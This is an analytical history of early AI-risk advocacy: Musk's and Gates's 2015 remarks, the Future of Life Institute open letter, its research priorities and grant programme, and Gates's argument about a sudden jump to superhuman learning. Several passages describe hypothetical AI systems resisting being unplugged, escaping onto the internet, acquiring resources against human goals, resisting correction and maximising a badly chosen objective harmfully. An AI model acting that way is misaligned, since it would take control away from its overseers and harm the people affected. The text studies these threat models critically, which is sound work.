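These are two different failures. The first depends on whether the machine maximises average or total happiness. If three people score 9, 6 and 3, their average is 6. Killing the least happy person raises the average to 7.5, and killing the next raises it to 9. The total falls from 18 to 15 and then to 9, so a machine that maximised the total would leave all three alive (unless somebody's score was below zero). The injections are a problem for both versions. The designers had to define happiness as something measurable, but their formula left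 out what people care about, and the machine found an easy way to raise the measurement. The example is close to Stuart Armstrong's heroin drips.

The happiness example improves on the spam filter because well-meaning people might really choose happiness as an objective, so nobody can dismiss it as silly. It also needs no elaborate additions to explain why the machine would choose the harmful option, since the injections would plainly raise the score. The machine would still have to be able to capture everyone, but in this interview, unlike at the summit, Musk had just said that this ability would come from rapid self-improvement. The badly chosen utility function would then lead the machine to use that ability harmfully.

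Back in the studio, with Musk absent, Tyson discussed this with Bill Nye, an engineer and television science presenter. Nye was unimpressed. He said that a fifth of the world's people had no electricity and would hardly notice if a superintelligence took over Chicago. Computers seem to run by themselves, he argued, only because somebody is "shoveling the coal". He asked why people couldn't just unplug the machine. Told that this assumed the machine would let them, he asked how it would have built whatever was supposed to stop them, and called it "a solvable problem".

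His question is a good one, and "it would not let you" doesn't answer it without an explanation of how the machine would stop you from unplugging it. Musk's Edge comment offers part of an answer, since a system that has escaped into the internet has no single plug to pull. The point about coal is harder to answer. A machine that kills or captures everybody would still need power stations, and for a good while it would need people to run them. This gives a clever machine a reason to be patient, but it is less clear that it should reassure the rest of us.

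In the same interview, Musk called himself a naturally optimistic person and thought a new dark age unlikely any time soon. He had said he was "quite worried" about superintelligence. About ten years later, an interviewer overstated the remark, telling Musk he had said that recursive self-improvement was the thing that "terrified" him most, according to Cockatoo's machine transcript of the conversation.

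## The open letter and Musk's $10 million for safety research, January to July 2015

Musk had already promised $10 million for research on the problem when Bill Nye told StarTalk's audience that it was solvable. The money went to the Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run non-profit in Boston whose president was Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT.

### Puerto Rico

The Future of Life Institute held a conference on the future of AI in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, paid for it, according to Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER, 2015), which Musk advised. The programme, preserved in the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), brought researchers from companies such as DeepMind together with economists, lawyers and people who had been writing about superintelligence for years.

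Musk spoke on the Sunday afternoon in a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" The other speakers were Bostrom, Tallinn and the Cornell computer scientist Bart Selman, and the panel included Vinge and Yudkowsky. Their topics included the likely outcomes of an intelligence explosion, containment, and whether "friendly AI" was feasible.

Musk's talk is not public. The organisers kept the press out, and nobody could pass on a talk without the speaker's permission. The programme links to slides from the other three speakers but not from Musk, who may not have had any. McMillan (2015), in *AI Has Arrived, and That Really Worries the World's Brightest Minds*, reported for *Wired* that Musk spoke about an intelligence explosion, which he and Stephen Hawking feared could one day doom humanity. This is weaker evidence about Musk than it looks, because the organisers had chosen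 the session's subject and he had mentioned self-improvement only in passing in his earlier public warnings.

### A mild letter

An open letter followed within a week. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reported on 11 January that more than 70 people had signed it, including Musk. According to the Future of Humanity Institute, Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, wrote the first draft with Tegmark and with Daniel Dewey of Bostrom's institute at Oxford.

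The letter's text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). (The page is dated 28 October, which cannot be when the letter first appeared.) The letter is four paragraphs long and mostly cheerful. It describes steady progress in AI and huge potential benefits, and calls an end to disease and poverty "not unfathomable". The signatories recommended more research on making AI systems "robust and beneficial", which they explained as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They did not ask for a slowdown or for regulation.

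The open letter's closest approach to a warning was the phrase "potential pitfalls". It does not contain the words "danger", "risk" or "superintelligence". Musk signed it, though its language was much milder than his own less than three months earlier, when he had called AI probably the biggest threat to humanity's survival and compared developing it to summoning a demon.

The letter was mild enough to attract both Yudkowsky and Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, as well as research leaders from Microsoft and IBM. More than 11,000 people eventually signed. A letter that repeated Musk's private forecast of serious danger within five or ten years would surely have attracted fewer. A signature is therefore poor evidence of what the signer thought about superintelligence, and people who cite the letter as proof that the experts agreed with Musk read far too much into it.

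### The priorities document

The letter came with a longer document of the same name. The version published later, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), suggested work on jobs, law and weapons, and split the computer science into four problems: proving that a system meets its specification (verification), ensuring that the specification is the right one (validity), keeping intruders out (security), and ensuring that people can still correct a system once it is running (control).

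The difference between verification and validity matters most here. A proof about a system has the form "if the environment satisfies φ, then the behaviour satisfies ψ". The system can still misbehave if φ is false or if ψ was a mistake. Russell and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner whose task is to pick up as much dirt as possible. It can spend all day emptying its container on the floor and cleaning up the same dirt. This satisfies ψ, but the designers should have asked for a clean floor. Musk's spam example describes the same failure, but with fatal results.

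The half of the document on long-term research covers the same four problems in more capable machines. Russell and colleagues wanted research on "corrigible" systems, which, unlike the grass-counter, do not resist correction. They also suggested work on "containers" to confine systems that might otherwise behave badly.

Self-improvement comes up as a problem for verification. Suppose machine A acts only when it can prove that the action is safe, and it is considering building a cleverer machine, B. A cannot check in advance everything B will do, because then B would hardly be cleverer. It has to argue in general terms that whatever B does will be safe because B also acts only on proofs of safety. But this assumes that B's proofs are reliable. An inconsistent system can prove anything, including that a disastrous action is safe, so if B uses the same logic as A, A must at least show that this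 logic is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules that out for any consistent system strong enough to do ordinary arithmetic. A therefore cannot approve B, even if B is in fact safe. It could approve a successor with a weaker logic, but that successor could only approve one with a weaker logic still.

Russell and colleagues did not know whether anyone could overcome this obstacle. It also offers limited reassurance, because it applies only to machines that require proof before rewriting themselves, not to those that do so by trial and error.

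Russell and colleagues discussed the intelligence explosion at the very end, mostly by quoting other people, and did not commit themselves either way. They quoted a panel that the AAAI, the main professional society for AI research, had convened in 2008 and 2009. The panel reported "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion", but it wanted researchers to define the term better and study the possibility. They also quoted a long-running Stanford study, which listed loss of control as a question worth investigating.

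"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence," the paper that accompanied the open letter, argued that the research was worth funding because the chance of very capable AI was not negligible, just as the chance of a house fire justifies buying home insurance. This is a reasonable argument for modest spending on research, but it doesn't help decide whether AI is the biggest threat that humanity faces.

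### The pledge

Musk announced his $10 million gift on 15 January. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he said, adding that he was giving the money because he agreed with them (Siegel 2015, *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*).

The institute later wrote that the researchers' widespread agreement had moved him to give the money. That agreement may explain the timing, but it can hardly have changed his mind about the danger, since he had been issuing warnings since June 2014 and had signed the letter himself. It did show him that respectable people were willing to do the work, which was not obvious in 2014. His statement "I agree with them" also understated his view, since his own warnings went well beyond anything the researchers had signed.

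### Giving the money away

The Future of Life Institute opened a grant competition on 22 January. The call for proposals used much stronger language than the letter. It said that creating AI at or above human level would be the biggest event in history, but that "it might also be the last, unless we learn how to avoid the risks". The institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) offered about $6 million for projects of up to three years, with the rest of Musk's money to follow. Applicants had to work on making AI safer or more beneficial, not more capable. Priority went to work that would still be useful if AI came to "greatly supersede current capabilities".

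Nearly 300 teams applied by 1 March. The institute screened short proposals, invited some teams to submit full ones by 17 May, and sent these to outside experts for confidential review. A panel ranked the full proposals in late June.

By then Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that had grown out of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had added $1,186,000 because it thought there were more good proposals than Musk's money would cover. One of its advisers, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, joined the review panel.

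The extra money also solved an accounting problem. Musk's $6 million had to be distributed at $2 million a year for three years. If the panel had spent $1.5 million of the first year's money on three-year projects and $500,000 on one-year projects, it would have had only $1.5 million of commitments in each of the next two years, and $1 million would have gone unspent. Open Philanthropy's grant made room for short projects, and its staff persuaded some applicants to spread their work over a longer period.

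Open Philanthropy was pleased with the result but had some complaints. The call had advertised project grants of $100,000 to $500,000, but the institute then told finalists that proposals under $100,000 stood a better chance. Some strong teams dropped out. Open Philanthropy suspected that the pressure on budgets was partly to blame, and that it might also help explain why there was so little work on deep learning. This was unfortunate because DeepMind's Atari program used deep learning, as have almost all the leading AI systems since.

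The institute announced 37 winners on 1 July, the week a new *Terminator* film opened. Musk had cited the original film on CNBC a year earlier, but Tegmark said the *Terminator* scenario "distracts from the real issues posed by future AI".

Tegmark (2015), in *And the winners are…*, gave a total of about $7 million, while the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* puts the first round at $6.5 million. The second figure is the better one for what the institute awarded, because Tegmark's covered recommended grants. If the $6.5 million includes all of Open Philanthropy's money, Musk's share was about $5.3 million. *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*, a news report reproduced by the Oxford Martin School, describes the institute as using his $10 million to fund the 37 projects, which is nearly double that share.

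The largest grant by far was $1.5 million for a joint Oxford–Cambridge centre, under Bostrom, to study what governments and companies should do about advanced AI. This was the part of the programme closest to Musk's remark at MIT about regulatory oversight. The grant also shows how small the field was. Musk had recommended Bostrom's book and was an adviser to the Cambridge half of the centre, and Dewey, who worked for Bostrom, had helped to run the competition. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) disclosed many friendships and shared employers between GiveWell's staff and the applicants, and one case of a shared house. There is no sign that any of these ties decided a grant, but they slightly qualify the claim that independent experts chose the winners.

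### The 37 projects

The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* summarises all of them. Some could go in more than one row, but they sort roughly like this:

| Problem | Projects | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Learning or encoding what people value | 8 | Inferring preferences from behaviour; teaching planning software what counts as harm |
| Errors, attacks and unfamiliar situations | 5 | Software that can tell when it is out of its depth |
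| Verifying software | 3 | Proofs that an inference program obeys the laws of probability |
| Explaining or policing a system's behaviour | 2 | Robots that answer questions about their choices |
| Systems that reason about or change themselves | 4 | Proofs about a successor's safety |
| Economics, law and professional ethics | 5 | Tax policy in a fully automated economy; legal liability for robots |
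| Weapons | 1 | Defining "meaningful human control" |
| Forecasting and choosing priorities | 4 | The speed of progress beyond human level |
| Policy centre | 1 | Oxford and Cambridge |
| Conferences and training | 4 | A summer school for gifted teenagers |

The weapons grant, $136,000 to Heather Roff, was about average, excluding the Oxford–Cambridge centre. Several governments had agreed that autonomous weapons should remain under meaningful human control but had not defined it. Roff planned to develop a definition with engineers, lawyers and diplomats, and to publish a database of weapons that were already partly autonomous.

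Owain Evans's project is typical of the largest group. Programs that learn what people want usually assume that people always choose what best satisfies their preferences, then calculate which preferences would explain their choices. Under that assumption, a student who plans to revise every evening but watches television instead would appear to have no interest in passing the exam, and a machine trying to help might make it easier to watch television. Evans proposed to build procrastination, impulsiveness and limited foresight into the model of the person, then compare the preferences it inferred with what people said they wanted. Russell, who had a grant for related work, similarly argued that humanity's failure to cure cancer is not evidence that people don't mind it.

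This research is aimed at the harmful-objective mechanism. If a machine can learn what people care about, nobody has to write a formula for happiness and get it wrong.

Ramana Kumar took on the problem of machines A and B. Other researchers had proposed partial ways around Gödel's theorem, but only as proofs on paper. Kumar planned to program a toy agent that used these methods to decide whether to modify itself, partly because existing proof-checking software could barely express this kind of reasoning. Working code would show where the methods failed, but not that a real system could use them, since a real system's effects on the world are much harder to describe in logic than a toy's.

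Bas Steunebrink, at the Swiss laboratory IDSIA, argued that proofs were the wrong approach because they rest on unrealistic assumptions about the world, and a machine that relied on them would gradually lose trust in its own successors. He proposed to study systems that make very small, reversible changes to themselves, test each one against experience, and keep the ones that work. Researchers would put the system under pressure early on to see whether it stuck to its constraints. This approach is far more practical than proof but less reassuring, because many changes that each passed a test might have a combined effect that nobody tested, and people might later be unable to reverse them.

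Selman's project came closest to asking whether there would be an intelligence explosion at all. He proposed to use complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. For some problems, the work grows exponentially. If a puzzle with *n* parts takes 2ⁿ steps, a machine a thousand times faster can manage only about ten more parts in the same time, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If thinking is mostly like that, recalcitrance rises steeply and self-improvement soon becomes very slow. If thinking is not like that, or if good approximations are enough, the theory sets no such limit. Selman planned to look at different categories of thinking separately, which seems right. He also claimed in his proposal that there was a "general consensus" that AI would reach human level within one or two decades, at least on a range of tasks. There was no such consensus on general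 human-level AI, and Russell and colleagues wrote that researchers' estimates varied widely.

Only three of the 37 projects (8 per cent), those of Kumar, Steunebrink and Selman, were mainly about self-improvement or how quickly AI would advance past human level. A broader count of projects mainly about machines that might become too capable for their makers to control would add the other two on systems that change themselves, the other three on forecasting, and Bostrom's centre, bringing the total to nine (24 per cent). One of the forecasters, Katja Grace, studied questions including whether technologies tend to advance in sudden jumps and when computers would match the brain's processing power. The second question bears on hardware overhang. Grace (2015) explained in *New funding for AI Impacts* that she had $49,310 for this work, enough for one part-time researcher for a year.

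### What the gift shows about Musk

The gift is good evidence that Musk meant what he had been saying. It also suggests that he was less fatalistic than his demon image, in which the precautions always fail, since nobody pays for safety research without thinking it might work.

Musk's donation is poor evidence about which runaway mechanism he had in mind. Someone who feared a harmful objective would fund research on objectives, but so would someone who feared recursive self-improvement, because a fast takeoff leaves no time to correct a bad objective afterwards. If anything, the mix of projects fits the first worry better, but it reflects the reviewers' choices, since there is no record of Musk choosing any of the projects. The known terms of his donation concerned its amount and timing.

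The danger that superintelligence would give its owner a monopoly fits the grants worst. A would-be monopolist would want a machine that reliably does what its owner wants, and most of the technical projects would have helped to build one. The policy centre was meant to consider "bad actors", but that was Bostrom's proposal, not Musk's. If Musk was already worried about who would own superintelligence, he did not show it until he put money into OpenAI at the end of the year.

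### What the programme achieved

The fullest assessment is Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), written when the projects had been running for a year and a half. The institute reported that grant holders had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and organized or taken part in 87 workshops. These figures show that the grant holders were active and that many researchers had encountered the subject, but they don't show whether any problem was nearer to a solution.

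Open Philanthropy had mixed views of the 37 projects. It thought that four were especially likely to help the field grow, and that another nine were promising and would probably not have happened otherwise. It would probably not have funded any of the six policy and strategy projects itself, and it thought that eight grants had gone to people in its own circle who might well have done similar work anyway. It had also become more worried about researchers relabelling their existing work as safety research without changing it. Some probably did, since budgets often averaged about $60,000 a year, less than the cost of a graduate student.

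The indirect effects may have mattered more. America's National Science Foundation consulted Russell, partly because of the open letter, and he got similar language into one of its own calls for proposals. The publicity might also have contributed to a military research programme on AI that can explain its decisions, though Open Philanthropy had no specific evidence for this.

Open Philanthropy had an interest in this assessment because it was judging its own grant. The institute's staff reviewed the text before publication, and many of the verdicts came from Dewey, who had helped draft the priorities and run the competition before Open Philanthropy hired him. He said his confidence was low, and the assessment is unflattering, which makes it more credible. But it leaves most projects unnamed to protect reputations, so readers cannot tell whether the work on self-modification was among the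 13.

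## Gates's statements, January to March 2015

Six days after Musk announced his $10 million gift, Gates said that he was closer to Musk than to the people who dismissed the danger. He had been much calmer before. In 2010, in an article about a book by the science writer Matt Ridley, he remarked that some people would put super-intelligent computers on a list of future problems. His own list had bioterrorism and pandemics on it, and he could foresee nothing else killing more than a billion people. (A forum thread, *Superintelligent AI mentioned as a possible risk by Bill Gates*, preserves the passage.)

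In May 2013, a young member of a television audience asked Gates whether AI would ever surpass the human mind. According to Emerj's *(All) Bill Gates' Artificial Intelligence Quotes*, Gates called this "a solvable problem" and thought that climate change and other troubles would come first. He expected it to take "at least five times as long as Ray Kurzweil says". Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, had predicted human-level machines by 2029, so Gates's estimate, perhaps made half in jest, was the 2090s or later.

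### Backchannel, 21 January

Steven Levy, a technology journalist, interviewed Gates for the online magazine Backchannel. The headline mentioned mobile banking first, and Levy introduced his question about AI as an unrelated one, asking whether the technology threatened society or even the survival of humanity. *Bill Gates*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the exchange.

Gates thought the matter was "definitely important to worry about", and he distinguished two threats. The first was that AI might replace human labour quickly enough to disrupt employment and take away the jobs that give people a sense of purpose. He did not expect a dramatic problem within ten years, but thought there could be one within 20 to 30. The second threat, which was further off, came from "so-called strong AI", by which he presumably meant a machine that could do whatever people can.

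He said very little about that machine. In his words, it "controls resources, so its goals are somehow conflicting with the goals of human systems". Of the four runaway mechanisms, this is closest to the harmful objective. Taken literally, "so" means that the machine's control of resources causes the conflict. Its aims might be harmless in themselves, but once it held the money and the power stations, people who needed them for something else would be in its way. Bostrom similarly argued that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to acquire resources. But Gates was talking, not writing, and may have used "so" only to join two halves of a sentence. He left the rest vague with "somehow", and did not explain how a machine would come to control anything or why its makers would let it.

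Gates then put himself "more in the Elon Musk, Bill Joy camp than, let's say, the Google camp". Joy was a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, and his 2000 essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* argued for halting research in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. But in the same answer, Gates said that he was certainly not with the people who wanted to stop things or slow them down. A reader on the forum found this combination odd. The two statements are consistent if Gates shared Joy's worry and rejected his remedy, but the "camp" is then a poor guide to policy. It is not a very good guide to the worry either, because Joy was mainly afraid of robots. In the 2010 thread, somebody counted 52 uses of "robot" or "robotics" in the essay and only one of "superintelligence", in a quotation from someone else.

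The term "the Google camp" is just as imprecise. *Bill Gates* (Crowe, 2015) noted that Larry Page, Google's chief executive, had discussed the subject without seeming to express concern, and Kurzweil worked there too. But Google also owned DeepMind, whose co-founder Shane Legg had said publicly in 2011 that AI was the danger this century that worried him most.

Some forum readers were reassured that someone as rich as Gates had noticed the danger of superintelligence. One of them said that nothing might come of it, because if AI was eleventh on his list of threats, he might be too busy with the first ten.

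### Reddit, 28 January

A week later, on a Wednesday, Gates took questions on Reddit. A user called beastcoin asked how much of an existential threat machine superintelligence would be, and whether end-to-end encryption of all internet activity would help, on the principle that the less the machines know, the better. Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking* printed the whole question and noted that Gates answered only half.

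"I am in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence," Gates wrote. He expected that machines would first do many jobs for us without being superintelligent, which he said should be good if we manage it well. "A few decades after that", the intelligence would be "strong enough to be a concern". He agreed with Musk "and some others", and did not understand why some people were not concerned.

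Newspapers quoted this statement more than anything else Gates said on the subject, although it contains less than the Backchannel interview. Gates did not mention goals, resources or conflict, or explain how machines would go from doing jobs to being a concern. What he wrote is consistent with machines that redesign themselves or that engineers improve every year, and with machines that disobey their owners or obey them far too well. His agreement with Musk does not show which he meant, because Musk had by then publicly illustrated the danger with a boot loader, a demon and a spam filter that kills people.

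Gates's dates are vague. If "after that" means after the labour problem he discussed in the Backchannel interview, and "a few decades" means 20 to 40 years, the concern begins between 2055 and 2085. But on Reddit Gates also seemed to expect robots to pick fruit and move hospital patients within about ten years (the word "years" is missing from his answer). Counting the same few decades from 2025 gives 2045 to 2065. Both men thought there was something to worry about, but either way Gates apparently expected it at least two decades later than Musk, who had privately given "10 years at most" for something seriously dangerous.

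Gates was cheerful in the rest of the session. According to Cosmos' *Bill Gates concerned about artificial intelligence*, he predicted that the next 30 years would bring more progress than ever, with computers becoming very good at vision, speech and translation. He said people would use robots "very extensively" once the machines could see and move easily. He was working with Microsoft on the Personal Agent, a project that would remember everything, help its user find things again and suggest what deserved attention. Asked what he would have done if Microsoft had failed, he said he would probably have become an AI researcher. When he started the company, he had worried that he would miss the chance to do basic work in the field, according to Latin Post's *Bill Gates Reddit Ask Me Anything* (2015).

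There is no contradiction here. Somebody who expects machines to be useful for several decades and dangerous afterwards has every reason to build a useful one now. The difficulty is that the same research leads from one stage to the next, and Gates did not say at what point, if any, he would want it to stop. (The Personal Agent would also have kept exactly the kind of record that beastcoin hoped to hide from the machines.)

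In March, Business Insider's *Bill Gates thinks super machines could eventually become smarter than humans* misquoted Gates's Reddit answer, describing him as "in the camp that is super concerned about artificial intelligence". In the original answer, "super" described the intelligence, not the concern. The misquotation turned a mild worry about machines several decades away into a severe worry about AI in general.

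The same Business Insider article, published on 19 March, reported a new interview with Ina Fried of the technology site Re/code. Gates again separated the threat to jobs from the threat of superintelligence. He said the labour problem "seems like it should be solvable", because it amounts to having too much wealth and needing to share it out, although the speed of the change worried him. He did not say this about machines more intelligent than people. He said he would like to spend time with "people who think they know how we avoid that", and mentioned that Musk had just given money and that Eric Horvitz of Microsoft had given money to Stanford. Business Insider nevertheless reported that both issues seemed solvable to Gates. He had held that view in 2013, but by March 2015 he went no further than saying that serious people were looking into superintelligence.

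### Boao, 29 March

At the Boao Forum for Asia, an annual conference on the Chinese island of Hainan, Gates described for the first time how superintelligence could become dangerous. He and Musk appeared at a breakfast session with Robin Li, the head of Baidu, China's largest search company.

That month Li had proposed a national project called "China Brain", in which he wanted the state, and the army in particular, to help make China a world leader in AI. Wan (2015), in *Bill Gates tells China to learn from Japan's mistakes*, reported that Gates thought it "fantastic" that China was paying for more basic research. But Gates also said that Japan's government had gone about its Fifth Generation AI project the wrong way in 1982, by choosing very specific goals and approaches. His remarks fit his January statement that he did not want to slow research down. They also suggest that he was not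 thinking about what might happen if one government, or its army, got superintelligence first.

The recording is poor, and Weintraub (2015) apologised for it when posting the video in *Baidu CEO Robin Li interviews Bill Gates and Elon Musk*. Printed versions of the conversation differ a good deal. The least reliable is in China Daily (2015), where Gates says it is very good that Musk has "invested in the development of AI". But according to *Gates & Musk discuss AI* (Tegmark, 2015), Gates called the Future of Life Institute's research programme "absolutely fantastic", and that programme, which Musk had paid for, excluded work on making AI more capable. China Daily also attributed to Musk a baffling remark about mathematical models, human evolution, silicon and the internet. This is almost certainly Gates's own argument, translated into Chinese and back into English.

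### The learning algorithm

33rd Square's *Bill Gates and Elon Musk Discuss Superintelligence and More* (2015) has a much better text of Gates's remarks. Gates said evolution had given people "a general purpose learning algorithm" and that it was running on "an extremely slow computer", and he pointed at his head. He said the computer had very little memory, and that to send data to another one "we have to use this funny mouth thing here". Whenever people build a new one, he said, "it starts over" and does not even know how to walk.

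(33rd Square has him say that people have "[no]" ability to send data to other computers, while Emerj has "(very limited)". The brackets show that each editor supplied the missing words. Emerj's guess is better, since Gates was sending data to a roomful of people at the time.)

Nobody had yet reproduced this algorithm in software. Once somebody did, Gates thought, "it's not clear you'll even know when you're just at the human level". The machine would be superhuman "almost as soon as that algorithm is implanted in silicon". It could then read everything on the internet, so people had in effect "been building the content base for the superintelligence".

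The argument has five premises:

1. People owe their intelligence to one general method of turning experience into knowledge.
2. The brain is a bad computer for running it. It is slow and forgetful, it communicates badly, and its contents die with it.
3. Somebody will write the method, or something equivalent, as software.
4. Computers that can run this software much faster than a brain will already exist by then, and they will be able to copy whatever it learns.
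5. Most of what people know will already be in a form that it can read.

If all of them hold, the software goes from not working to superhuman in a very short time.

Gates was describing an overhang in both hardware and content. In his argument, the same algorithm learns to read and then reads the whole internet, without ever improving its own design. Good's intelligence explosion requires a machine that can alter its own code or write a successor, whereas Gates's machine could get through the internet very quickly without doing either. If computers were as slow as brains and nobody had written anything down, Gates's machine would have to learn slowly from experience, as people do, but Good's loop of self-improvement could still run.

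In January, Quartz reported that Gates was joining Musk and Stephen Hawking, and quoted Hawking's fear that AI would "redesign itself at an ever-increasing rate", which is I. J. Good's mechanism. By the end of March it was clear that Gates had a different mechanism in mind. Self-improvement might still follow the jump to superhuman ability, since a superhuman machine would presumably be good at programming.

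### Twenty years in a week

Suppose that the software runs at 1,000 times human speed, so that it gets through twenty years of learning in about 7.3 days. If its makers start it on a Monday morning, it has a six-year-old's experience by Wednesday and a school-leaver's by Sunday night. Researchers who tested it every second Monday would find no learning at the first test and the equivalent of 38 years at the second. They would miss the point at which it reached human level, which is what Gates meant by not knowing when you are there.

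Copying makes the difference larger. A surgeon's student has to spend years learning what the surgeon already knows, but the machine's makers can copy the trained program onto as many computers as they own. After one week of training, a thousand copies, each working at 1,000 times human speed, would do a million years of human work every year.

The reading figures in the table below are based on 100,000-word books and a person who reads 250 words a minute without sleeping. The Library of Congress has catalogued about 24 million books.

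| Task | One person | One machine at 1,000 times human speed | 1,000 such machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years of study | 20 years | 7.3 days | 7.3 days, if one studies and the rest copy it |
| Reading 24 million books | 18,000 years | 18 years | 1 week |
| A trial that follows patients for a year | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |

Gates did not discuss a problem with the thousand machines in the middle row. After a week, each has read a different 24,000 books, but none has read the whole library. Copying one trained program a thousand times is easy, but whether a thousand programs that have each learned something different can feasibly be combined depends on how the algorithm stores what it has learned. If they can't, the machines would have to communicate what they have read to each other, though they could do so faster than people can by speaking.

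Speed alone also may not make a mind superhuman. In his 1993 essay, Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. It probably would not. Gates's machine starts with the human method, so the comparison weakens his argument less, but a mediocre physicist might not produce general relativity in a thousand years of thought either. Memory and copying help. Even with ordinary talent, a machine that remembered everything it read in every subject would notice connections that no specialist could.

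### How well the premises hold up

There is some evidence that people have one general learning method. In work published in 2000, Mriganka Sur's group at MIT rerouted nerves from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. That part came to respond to light, and the ferrets could see with it, though less sharply. The same tissue can apparently learn very different tasks. DeepMind's Atari program is a modest parallel in software, since one algorithm learned seven games.

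Gates's remark about walking weakens his argument, however. Human babies can't walk, but foals can within hours of birth, before they have had much time to learn. Foals evidently inherit a good deal besides a learning method, and humans may too, in less visible ways, such as a readiness to pick up language. Software with the learning method but none of this inheritance might need much more experience than a child does. If it needed a hundred times as much, the week in the example would become about two years.

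He also needs the algorithm to be all or nothing. If somebody first writes software that learns a tenth as well as a person, and somebody else then improves it to a fifth, he runs into the Center on Long-Term Risk's point about the machine that reads like a six-year-old, and the jump shrinks to a small step. Gates can reply that learning might not work like this, because an algorithm with one essential part missing may learn almost nothing. That is possible, and some inventions have been like that, but he gave no reason to think that this would be one of them. (He was still waiting for the reading part two years later, when he maintained that a computer could not pass a test, according to the World Economic Forum's *The breakthrough Bill Gates is waiting for* (2017).)

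Thinking faster does not make the rest of the world go faster, as the bottom row of the table shows. Computer engineers have a formula for this, known as Amdahl's law. If a fraction *f* of a job goes *s* times faster and the rest goes no faster at all, the job as a whole goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

If *s* is 1,000 and nine tenths of the job is pure thought, the factor is only 9.9. In the worked example, if a tenth of the twenty years had to be spent waiting, the machine would need two years and a week instead of a week. Most of what people learn in their first twenty years involves some waiting, because they learn by trying things and dealing with other people, who respond slowly.

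The content overhang is a partial answer to this. Other people have already done many experiments and written them up, and a machine that reads the results need not repeat them. Mathematics and programming involve little waiting anyway. So the machine might become superhuman at those within a week but remain an ordinary, though very well-read, doctor for years. That isn't strictly superintelligence, which has to cover nearly every field, but a machine that could outdo every programmer might still be dangerous.

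The premise that the software will run fast from the start depends on how much computing the brain does, which nobody knows. The brain is "an extremely slow computer" in the sense that a neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a processor goes through billions of cycles. But the brain has something like a hundred trillion connections, all working at once. Estimates of its computing power differ enormously, and 10¹⁶ operations a second is somewhere in the middle. The fastest supercomputer of 2015, Tianhe-2 in Guangzhou, could do about 3.4 × 10¹⁶, so on this estimate it could have run the algorithm at about three times human speed. Running it at 1,000 times human speed would have taken about 300 such machines. Twenty years of learning would have taken six years on Tianhe-2, so people would have noticed the software reaching human level.

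This calculation assumes that the software arrives in 2015, which Gates did not expect. If computing power doubles every 18 months, a delay of 30 years allows 20 doublings, a factor of about a million. His argument is therefore stronger on his own long timetable than it would have been on Musk's short one. It still depends on the extra hardware going unused, and researchers usually use it up as it appears. First versions tend to be wasteful, and people tend to get them working on the biggest machine they can afford.

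Even if all five premises hold, they show only that a machine would be very capable, not that it would be harmful. At Boao, Gates did not say what goals the machine would have. In January he had spoken about conflicting goals but had not explained where the machine's power would come from. Together, the two remarks make a complete argument that an overhang could make a machine powerful and a bad objective could make it harmful. Musk's spam filter example included the bad objective but not the power.

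### "A few decades" and "almost as soon as"

Gates gave different timescales in January and March because he was measuring different intervals. On Reddit in January, he wrote that decades would pass between the time when machines do many of our jobs and the time when their intelligence is a concern. At Boao in March, he spoke of almost no time at all, counting from the moment somebody gets the learning algorithm to work. He can consistently expect a long period in which nobody has the algorithm, followed by a sudden jump in machine intelligence. On his own dates, machines might take over more and more work until about 2055 without being able to learn as people do. Somebody might then find the missing method, and a week later a machine would have had the equivalent of twenty years of education.

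His other remarks fit this reading. He said at Boao that nobody had the algorithm in software yet. In June, when the *Financial Times* asked whether people needed to worry about robots taking over, he replied that they "will be benign for quite some time", as quoted in ForexLive's *Bill Gates on the long-robots/short-humans trade*. His 2017 statement that the control problem was not "imminent" is also compatible with a jump after a long wait, although Futurism reported it as a disagreement with Musk.

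This reading is still a reconstruction of what Gates meant. On Reddit he wrote that "the intelligence" would become strong enough to be a concern, which sounds more like gradual improvement in the same machines than a sudden discovery. He may have changed his mind between January and March, or he may not have considered the two statements together.

If this is what he meant, the danger could be "a few decades" away and still arrive with hardly any warning. Years of progress in fruit-picking robots would not show how close anyone was to the algorithm, and after the jump at the end there would be no time to start work on safety. This would explain why Gates could put the danger so far off and still ask of those who dismissed it, "How can they not see what a huge challenge this is?" The explanation depends entirely on the jump being sudden, which AI researchers denied. Dileep George, a co-founder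 of Vicarious, had already told Popular Science, in *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015), that nobody would create superintelligence suddenly or by accident.

### Musk's nuclear comparison

Musk spoke about AI before Gates did, and he talked about containment. The longest text of his remarks is in CSER's *Bill Gates and Elon Musk on the "Huge Challenge" of Artifical Intelligence* (2015). He compared AI with nuclear research, saying, "Releasing the energy is easy; containing that energy safely is very difficult." He said AI might turn out well or badly, and that it could be "catastrophically bad" if there were an equivalent of a nuclear meltdown.

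A nuclear meltdown is a better comparison than nuclear weapons, which Musk used in his tweet of August 2014. A meltdown is an accident in a machine that people built for a good purpose, and it happens when a reactor loses its cooling and the fuel melts. A reactor also has no malice, unlike the demon in Musk's comparison of October 2014.

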